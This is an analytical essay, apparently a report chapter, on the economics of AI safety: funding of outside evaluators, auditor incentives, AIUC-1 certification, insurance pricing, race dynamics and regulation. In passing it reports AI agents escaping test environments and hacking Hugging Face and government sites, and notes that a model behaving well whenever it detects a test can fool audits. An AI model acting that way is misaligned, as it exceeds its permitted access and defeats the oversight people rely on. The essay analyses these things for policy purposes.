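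METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators needed this access because they couldn't read such long transcripts themselves and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Three people working for six days would cost about $22,000 at $300,000 a year each. Even if the project took much more work than that, computing was probably the larger expense. This fits Hobbhahn's prediction that computing could become Apollo's largest cost within a few years.

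The investigators refused a fee, but they weren't fully independent because they still needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

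METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. A paid supplier would face the same pressure and would also risk losing its next contract.

Donations made Redwood's part possible. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36 million in November 2025. Berger told Smith that this kind of organization "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He runs the foundation that funded Redwood, but the investigation supports his claim, because nobody could have sold one to OpenAI in July without years of earlier research that no customer had ordered.

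Luthien, a small organization that builds tools for coding agents, decided to convert from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation partly because grants arrived too slowly for a fast-moving market. It had also joined a start-up program that accepts only for-profit organizations. Rules like that can push a group to become a company before it knows whether it has a product to sell.

Future grants also depend partly on the companies that the recipients investigate. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, but only part of it would go to AI safety. Coefficient, for example, also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and expects to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026.

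In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning its funding rises and falls with their share prices. If those shares lost half their value, Ransohoff's $37 billion would shrink to about $18 billion. A serious accident could both lower share prices and create an urgent need for more investigators. Donors who still hold shares would also lose money if an investigator they support found something alarming.

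This dependence is only partial so far. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Grants from a fortune like theirs can also pay for work that AI companies don't want done, which customer demand will not fund.

### Work that has no buyer

Hobbhahn thinks market feedback would harm some research, because a company with no obvious product would have to change direction until it found one. His main example is theoretical work, such as agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. A theorem about this might be essential for controlling very capable AI, but once someone publishes it, every developer can use it without paying. Keeping it secret would protect the revenue but prevent other developers from using it to make their AI safer.

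Most governance research has the same difficulty. A consultant can charge a company for help with its internal safety rules, but a study of which rules a government should impose has no obvious customer. The companies rich enough to pay for it would also have the most at stake in its conclusions. Hobbhahn recommends leaving most of this work to nonprofits, or to small teams inside larger organizations that shield them from the need to make a profit.

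Ralston invests in safety companies, but he thinks markets are unlikely to solve some of the gravest problems, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival and governments that use AI surveillance to stay in power permanently. He wants public investment, international cooperation and continued research to address these problems.

Many projects are harder to classify, because nobody knows whether a new method will sell until someone tries to sell it. Hobbhahn suggests paying researchers for six months to find out, before they choose between a company and a nonprofit. If they found customers, the funder would get shares in the new company. Otherwise, the money would count as a donation.

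## Audits, certificates and insurance

Imagine a software company whose AI agent processes invoices. An independent audit of the agent would cost the company $80,000 a year, including staff time, and would prevent accidents that cost it $10,000 a year on average. Buying the audit would therefore lose the company $70,000 a year. Then a bank offers a contract that would bring in $200,000 a year in profit, but only if the agent has a safety certificate. Buying the audit would now leave the company $130,000 a year better off, although it would prevent no more accidents than before.

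Most companies that pay for assurance, meaning independent checking against a standard, do so because a buyer, an insurer or a government asks for proof. The standard lists what the proof must cover, and an auditor charges the company to check it. The result has to affect something the company cares about, such as a sale, an insurance premium or a fine. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, advertised its new certificate for AI agents in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). It presumably expects finance departments to ask for one.

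The drawback is that the company in the example needs a certificate, and a lenient audit would win the same contract.

### The White House accord

The largest new demand for AI audits came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

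The two-page accord calls for four layers of checks but sets no dates. The companies agreed on dates in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Its job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop it from hacking other systems | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
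| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive everyone's reports and make sure staff fix problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

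The accord creates a demand for auditors but sets no common standard for them to apply and states no penalty for failing. A developer can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor. Its minimum standards, which it writes itself, are due a month later. An auditor might then confirm that the developer follows its own rules without asking whether they are strict enough. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, which could improve this.

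Even the auditor's job is unclear. The accord describes an auditor who assesses controls, but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes one hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor assessing a control might test whether an alarm goes off when an agent leaves its test environment, and whether anyone responds. Monitoring the model would take continuous access and more technical staff, and would probably cost far more.

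The Jerusalem Post's report doesn't name any auditor that the six have hired, or give any fees or terms. OpenAI and Anthropic already work with outside evaluators, who are obvious candidates for the job. The accord doesn't define an auditor, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that the agreements it signed in November with Apollo, METR and two other assessors already meet its commitment.

### When a company chooses its own auditor

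Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that this missing definition is the accord's main weakness. The accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't specify who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, so strict qualification rules could bring it business and keep out some of its competitors. The criticism is still fair, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

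Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favorable report. Every sentence in the report may be true, but customers could mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. The problem is worse if the evaluator helped design the controls it is checking.

An auditor can have a financial reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $50,000 a year from a client that will stay five more years if it passes and leave if it fails. Failing the client costs the auditor $250,000. If passing a dangerous product would cost the auditor $5 million in lawsuits and lost clients, but only if someone discovers the mistake, leniency is more profitable on average as long as the chance of discovery is below 5%. For a rare kind of AI failure, the chance could easily be that low.

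Leniency also reduces what honest developers earn from safety work. In an earlier example, a firm would pay $100 for an ordinary agent and $120 for a safer one, the safety work cost $15, and half of all agents were safer. Suppose an auditor passes every safer agent and also a share f of the ordinary ones. The extra revenue from being safer is then

20 × (1 − f)/(1 + f).

The safety work brings in $16.36 if the auditor passes 10% of ordinary agents, which makes it worth doing, but only $6.67 if the auditor passes half of them. The work breaks even when the auditor passes one in seven, so even an honest auditor can ruin the market for safer agents by being a little too lenient.

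An auditor's access to the software matters as much as its honesty. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an article about accountants as auditors of AI, says that developers rarely let outsiders check their software. An auditor that depends on the developer for both its fee and its evidence can't easily insist on seeing more.

### Changing who hires and pays

Desai proposes that auditors disclose their commercial relationships before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods, and submit their work to independent review. Their reports would state what they left out. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, and says that judging a whole AI system takes both the expertise of technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and that of professional auditors, who know how to test whether a company's controls work.

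Disclosure helps a careful reader, but it doesn't change the auditor's incentives. The rules for financial auditing have gone further, mainly after scandals. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, made an independent committee of each company's board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a regulator to inspect audit firms.

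The accord borrows part of this design. Its board committee would receive the auditor's reports, which makes it harder for managers to hide a bad one. But Mascellino describes the committee's role as oversight and receiving reports, so managers could still choose the auditor. No outside body inspects the auditors either.

Accountants have not settled the question of auditor independence in their own profession. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main US body, was reviewing how private equity and technology affect it.

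A more radical remedy has good experimental evidence behind it, though from a very different industry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut pollution.

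In a similar system for AI, the six signatories could pay into a fund and an outside body could assign the auditors. In the example above, rechecking one certificate in ten would raise the expected cost of a false pass to $500,000, twice what the auditor gains from it, if the recheck finds the mistake. Mistakes would be harder to find than in a pollution audit, where a second team can measure smoke from the same chimney, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may give both teams the same wrong result. Only a few organizations can evaluate frontier models, and developers would be reluctant to open their systems to an auditor they hadn't chosen.

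### AIUC-1

BlackLine's certificate, AIUC-1, is for companies that sell AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes a list of more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An outside auditor examines the company's evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent itself every three months. Those tests matter because a developer can replace the underlying model between audits. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

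In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common audit in which a licensed accountant examines a company's controls over its information systems. They call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

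SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover different failures. A SOC 2 audit of the invoice company might confirm that unauthorized employees can't open customers' records. It wouldn't normally test whether a fraudster could persuade the company's agent to send those records out. AIUC-1 is meant to cover the agent.

More firms are starting to sell audits. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, which is relevant to Desai's description of the joint offering as promising. The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its own accreditation in November, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of a company's policies and operational controls. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may get certified in five to ten weeks.

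Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an "AI agent", so the company being certified decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. A bank could see the certificate and then buy another of the company's agents, which the audit didn't cover. The company also chooses its auditor, as it does under SOC 2. Zeltser writes that SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility.

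The certificate is probably weakest on the dangers that matter most to outsiders. According to CompliancePoint's summary, companies must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, and Zeltser warns that in some of these categories documents alone can meet the requirement. A certified agent may therefore have gone through thousands of tests for leaks and false statements but have only a written policy as evidence that it won't help a terrorist.

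Experience with cybersecurity certificates gives some hope that even basic checks are useful. The British government reports that organizations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organizations are more likely to join, which must account for some of the difference. No comparable figure exists yet for AI agents.

### The company that certifies and insures

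AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, which were inflated partly because the companies being rated paid the agencies. AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes an accident.

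The strength of this answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says traditional insurers back AIUC's policies. Suppose AIUC would earn $8,000 by certifying a doubtful agent, which would add $30,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $22,000 and should refuse. If the insurers backing it paid 90% of them, AIUC would bear only $3,000 and come out $5,000 ahead. Those insurers would then have to monitor AIUC's standards themselves, which they have a strong incentive to do.

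The first policy went to ElevenLabs in February 2026. The company makes AI voice agents for work such as customer support, and says its platform runs more than three million of them. The policy covers financial losses caused by data leaks and by hallucinations, which are false statements that a model invents. These are mostly harms to paying customers.

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects insurance to do for AI what it did for cars. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports his argument that an agent that passes the audit could get better terms, much as a driver pays less to insure a car with airbags. Kvist, who sells the product, also predicted a $500 billion market by 2030. The comparison with cars is imperfect because a company seeking AIUC-1 certification chooses its own auditor, whereas carmakers are not the customers for the crash-test ratings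 produced by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

### How an insurer prices a risk

An insurer starts with the expected cost, which is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. If the invoice company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $5 million, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. The insurer then adds an amount for staff, profit and the reserves it must hold. If that comes to $20,000, the premium is $70,000.

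A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident saves $25,000 a year in expected losses, so it is worth up to that much to the company. But an insured company gets this benefit only if the insurer lowers its premium. The table shows what happens if the safeguard costs $15,000 a year.

| Company's position | Yearly cost without safeguard | Yearly cost with safeguard | Gain from safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
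| No insurance | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Insurance at a flat price | $70,000 | $85,000 | −$15,000 |
| Insurance priced after an audit | $70,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |

Insurance can make a company less careful. If the premium is the same with or without a safeguard, the company pays for the safeguard and the insurer saves money on claims. The insurer can restore some of the incentive by making the company pay the first part of any loss, but to reward a particular safeguard, it needs evidence that the safeguard exists and works. Insurers therefore have a reason to demand audits that companies would never have ordered themselves.

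The 1% is hard to estimate. An insurer with 200 such customers would expect two claims a year, but it would have a 13% chance of seeing none. If the true risk were half as high, that chance would be 37%, so the insurer couldn't tell from one year without claims which risk is right. Car insurers can draw on decades of accident data, but a new model may replace an AI agent within months. AIUC's simulated attacks provide some of the missing data. However, an agent that fails 2% of the tests won't necessarily have an accident in 2% of its tasks, because the tests are deliberately harder than ordinary work.

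Insurers also have to guess what courts will decide. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, and that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such cases should increase demand for insurance, but they also make it harder to price until courts decide who is responsible for what an agent does.

### When one fault causes a thousand claims

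Insurance works best when customers have accidents at different times. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with an independent 1% chance of losing $5 million in a given year, it expects ten claims totaling $50 million. The chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%, so an insurer that collects $50 million in premiums and keeps another $50 million in reserve can nearly always pay.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the danger is a single flaw that would hit them all at once. Each company still has a 1% risk, and the expected total is still $50 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $5 billion in one year out of a hundred.

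| | Separate accidents | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per company | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Reserve needed beyond premiums | $50 million | $4.95 billion |
| Cost of the reserve per company, at 8% a year | $4,000 | $396,000 |
| Price before other expenses | $54,000 | $446,000 |

Few companies would pay $446,000 a year to cover an expected loss of $50,000. The insurer can refuse to cover losses from the shared flaw, limit its total payout, or insure fewer companies that use the same model. This problem is hard to avoid because a handful of developers supply so many businesses.

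The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at the time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once.

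Developers themselves have trouble buying enough cover. A month earlier, the same newspaper reported that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Both reports are a year old, and AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs shows that insurers have since become willing to cover some agents. But an insurer takes on much less by covering a voice agent's wrong answers than by covering everything a frontier model might do.

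### Losses too large to insure

The expected-cost calculation fails for a large enough disaster, because no insurer could pay for the damage. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance is worth $5 million a year to society.

An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that in a disaster. If it considers only its own losses, it values the safeguard at half of one-millionth of $10 billion, or $5,000 a year. Most policies also limit the payout. With a $5 million limit, the safeguard saves the insurer $2.50 a year.

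| Who bears the loss | Most they can lose | Yearly value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $5 million |
| Insurer without a policy limit | $10 billion | $5,000 |
| Insurer with a $5 million limit | $5 million | $2.50 |

Even if an auditor could measure the chance of disaster perfectly, the insurer would have no reason to offer a discount of more than $2.50. Insurers are likely to pay for checks on leaked records and mistaken refunds, but not for checks on whether a model could help someone make a virus. The accord does ask developers to have outsiders check their controls on biological and chemical dangers, but it sets no deadline for the audit.

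## Competition that pushes firms to cut safety, and attempts to bind them all

A developer that cuts safety work keeps the extra sales, while its rivals and the public share the harm if something goes wrong. According to the race argument, this can lead developers to skip tests they think are worth doing.

In an earlier example, a six-week delay cost a developer $300 million in lost sales, plus $480 million if a rival released its model first and took customers. Suppose two developers, A and B, each worth $500 billion, are deciding whether to spend six weeks on tests. Each developer that skips the tests adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of a disaster that would destroy both companies and cost everyone else $10 trillion.

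| | A's result | B's result | Expected harm to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | −$300 million | −$300 million | 0 |
| Only A skips | −$20 million | −$1,280 million | $10 billion |
| Both skip | −$1,000 million | −$1,000 million | $20 billion |

A is $280 million better off skipping the tests, whatever B does. It avoids the $300 million delay and has customers worth $480 million more than if it had tested, while its own share of the added risk is only $500 million. B reasons the same way, so both skip, and each ends up $700 million worse off than if both had tested.

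The result depends on how dangerous it is to skip the tests.

| Added risk from each developer that skips | What each does on its own | Would both want a rule that binds them? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 in 10,000 | Skips | No |
| 3 to 16 in 10,000 | Skips | Yes |
| Above 16 in 10,000 | Tests | They would test anyway |

Only the middle row is a race in the strict sense, where the developers would welcome a rule that stopped them both from skipping. In the top row they would oppose such a rule, although everyone else could expect to lose up to $6 billion if they both skipped. Two executives with the same incentives can therefore disagree about regulation just because they disagree about the risk.

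### A model of the race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that choose how much to spend on safety, not just whether to test. Each developer buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Its performance is

p = B × X_p^β

and its safety is

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly extra computing power helps. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times as much computing power to double its performance.

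The exponent θ represents the alignment tax. If θ is large, each gain in performance makes the system much harder to keep safe. If it is negative, better performance makes the system safer.

With two developers, the chance that one of them wins the race is its share of their combined performance:

q = p/(p + rival's p).

The winner gets a prize worth 1, but only if there is no disaster. If there is one, each developer pays a cost d. A developer therefore tries to maximize

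σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p),

where σ is the chance that no disaster happens. In the main version of the model either developer can cause one, so σ is the first developer's chance of avoiding a disaster multiplied by the second's. The formula contains the developer's own loss from a disaster but not its rival's or the public's.

Now suppose both developers double all their computing power and divide it as before. Each one's odds of safety change by a factor of

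2^(α − θβ).

The table uses α = β = 0.5 and starts each developer at odds of 9 to 1.

| θ | Change in odds | New odds for each developer | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +19% | 10.7 to 1 | 81% rises to 84% |
| 1 | none | 9 to 1 | stays at 81% |
| 1.5 | −16% | 7.6 to 1 | 81% falls to 78% |

When θ is 1.5, the developers spend twice as much on safety and still become more dangerous, because their safety work doesn't keep up with their systems' growing capabilities.

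In practice, developers would also divide their computing power differently if its price changed. Jensen and colleagues solved for what competing developers would choose and found the same threshold. If the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only when θ > α/β. The paper's introduction words this condition differently, but the equations support this version.

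A tax on AI chips would therefore help if θ were 1.5 and do harm if it were 0.5. Jensen and colleagues don't estimate θ. They cite Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless models as a sign that safety might keep pace as models grow, but that work concerned chatbots much weaker than today's agents. If θ is above the threshold, falling computing prices make the race more dangerous each year, even if no developer becomes more reckless.

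### Giving one developer an advantage

Cloud providers often give one developer cheaper computing power than another. In the model, a small discount can make a disaster more likely, but a very large one can make it almost impossible.

With a small discount, the favored developer buys more computing power for everything, which lowers its safety if θ is high. The rival is still close enough to win, so the rival may cut safety to keep up. With a very large discount, the rival can hardly compete, and the favored developer gains little from improving performance further.

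| Leader's performance | Chance of winning | Chance after doubling its performance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as rival's | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 9 times rival's | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 99 times rival's | 99% | 99.5% | half a point |

A developer that is almost certain to win has more to lose from a disaster, since it would lose nearly the whole prize. It therefore spends its cheap computing power on safety.

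Jensen and colleagues found that giving a discount to the more careful developer can backfire if "careful" means that the developer expects to lose more from a disaster. The less careful rival responds by cutting safety, perhaps by more than the careful developer can make up for. If the less careful developer got the discount instead, it would feel less pressure to cut safety, and the careful one wouldn't cut its own much in response.

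Amodei makes nearly the opposite argument for Anthropic. He argues that his "race to the top" works better if the careful company leads, because others then copy its practices. For example, when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

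Both effects could be real. A cheap practice that attracts engineers may spread easily, while a six-week delay that loses customers probably won't. But Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he runs the company the argument favors.

The model has limits. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving many numerical examples, but did not prove them mathematically. The race in the model also happens once and has a single winner, whereas several AI developers sell competing models at the same time. And if developers want better performance for its own sake, even a very large discount might not lead them to concentrate on safety.

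### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the hurry to competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

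Calendar time alone can't show whether testing got worse, because an automated test might try more attacks in a day than a person could in a month. But automated tests mainly check for failures that someone already expects, and a danger that took two months to find was presumably unexpected.

Some safety reports also came out after the models they described. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took more than a month to publish its report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model. The companies may have finished their tests before release, but people who used the models in the meantime couldn't know whether they had.

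### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can also write competition into its safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

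Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause and complained that OpenAI had made tests for disinformation optional. The Decoder noted that the changes came shortly after the reports of shortened testing.

The clause makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give them. The clause makes much less sense for models that act against their users or escape from a test environment, because a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger from the first. The clause also lets the least careful developer of a high-risk system lower OpenAI's minimum safety standard.

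Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception but also a firmer promise. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy specified the protections needed at each level of capability to keep the risk acceptable.

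Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive made the race argument almost word for word, saying it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

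Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had given up hard commitments and would instead decide case by case whether benefits exceed risks. He thought it better to say so openly than to break the promise quietly later. Some outsiders felt misled because employees had told them the policy would bind the company.

The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires risk reports, sets rules for outside review, and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. TIME reported in February that Anthropic had promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A promise like this applies only when delay would least harm a company's competitive position, since a leader can pause without falling behind.

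### Losses, contracts and share listings

The leading developers have large bills to pay whether or not a model is ready. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, and had committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Those commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web.

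Commitments like these make a delay more expensive. If a delay also makes investors doubt a developer's growth, the developer may find it harder to raise the money for its next payment.

Listing shares brings in cash, which gives a company more time, but the new shareholders expect growth and can sell if it slows. A listing also requires the company to disclose decisions such as Anthropic's earlier training delay.

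None of this proves that financial pressure has caused a particular company to skip a particular test. To show that, outsiders would need to know what the company would have done with more money. Decisions about testing have also involved fear of rivals, pressure from governments and honest disagreement about the risk.

### Developers that slowed down anyway

Competition does not always keep a leading developer from stopping first, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. It halted development in July after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Heath (2026) reported in August that it had moved resources to safety, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused again after reviewing incidents in which its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses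 training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks in November and had earlier restricted Mythos to approved users. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave something up. Altman acknowledged that the shift towards safety would have a cost, but he thought it was justified to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

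The cost of a pause in training is hard to judge. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause that freed computing power for paying customers would have recovered part of its cost.

OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents that had publicly embarrassed the company. They therefore fit a modified version of the race argument, in which developers cut safety until an accident convinces them that the risk is high enough to make testing worthwhile even if they do it alone. In the first example, that threshold is a risk of about 16 in 10,000. Relying on accidents to prompt testing works only if the first one is small enough to learn from.

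### Standards and fines

A law that requires the same minimum safety work from every developer can remove the advantage of cutting safety. If both developers in the first example have to test for six weeks, neither loses customers to the other, and the cost to each falls from $780 million to $300 million. The White House accord calls for similar effort from six companies, but it is voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

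For a company with sales of $68 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If skipping tests would save a developer $780 million, testing would be cheaper only if the developer expected at least a 38% chance of that fine. The Commission must therefore be good at finding violations as well as able to punish them. A ban from the European market could cost a developer far more than the fine.

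Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations under the Act of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had disclosed that agents broke out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to this kind of testing because it exempts research. If they are right, the Act covers models on sale but not some of the most dangerous moments in their development.

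OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models under the AI Act, and an older voluntary framework, which can go beyond what the law requires. Competition could still lead OpenAI to relax the voluntary framework, but a rival's carelessness wouldn't reduce OpenAI's legal duties.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. Both require large developers, generally those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow their safety rules and to report serious incidents. California's law also requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model, which should prevent reports from arriving a month late.

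| Law | Maximum fine | Time for a $68 billion company to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days |
| California | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |

The state fines are too small to outweigh the gain from a faster release. Their main effect is probably on reputation, because a court finding would give customers and investors a reason to distrust the company.

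Laws that make companies follow their own rules can encourage them to promise less. A developer that promises to pause may break the law if it doesn't, a risk it can avoid by promising only to "consider" a pause. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after California's law took effect, though it gave other reasons and the timing may be a coincidence. Even so, a regulator that wants firm commitments will probably have to write them itself.

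The effect of a minimum safety standard also depends on how strict it is. In Tsoy's model, a minimum has no effect if companies already meet it, and Laufer and colleagues showed that a weak one can reduce safety. Amodei proposes that US law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the speed of development, which would be much stricter than the state laws.

### Liability

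Lawmakers could instead let developers choose their own tests and make them pay for any harm. Suppose skipping tests adds 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $20 billion but the developer only $2 billion, through damaged reputation and lost sales. Skipping the tests saves the developer $780 million and adds only $100 million to its expected losses, so it skips them. If it also had to pay for the harm to outsiders, skipping the tests would add at least $1 billion to its expected losses, so it would run them.

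Like insurance, liability works only for harm that a company can afford to pay for. Victims must also show which system caused the harm. A case may take years, so a developer that needs a successful release this quarter might give little weight to the eventual verdict.

### A shared limit on capability

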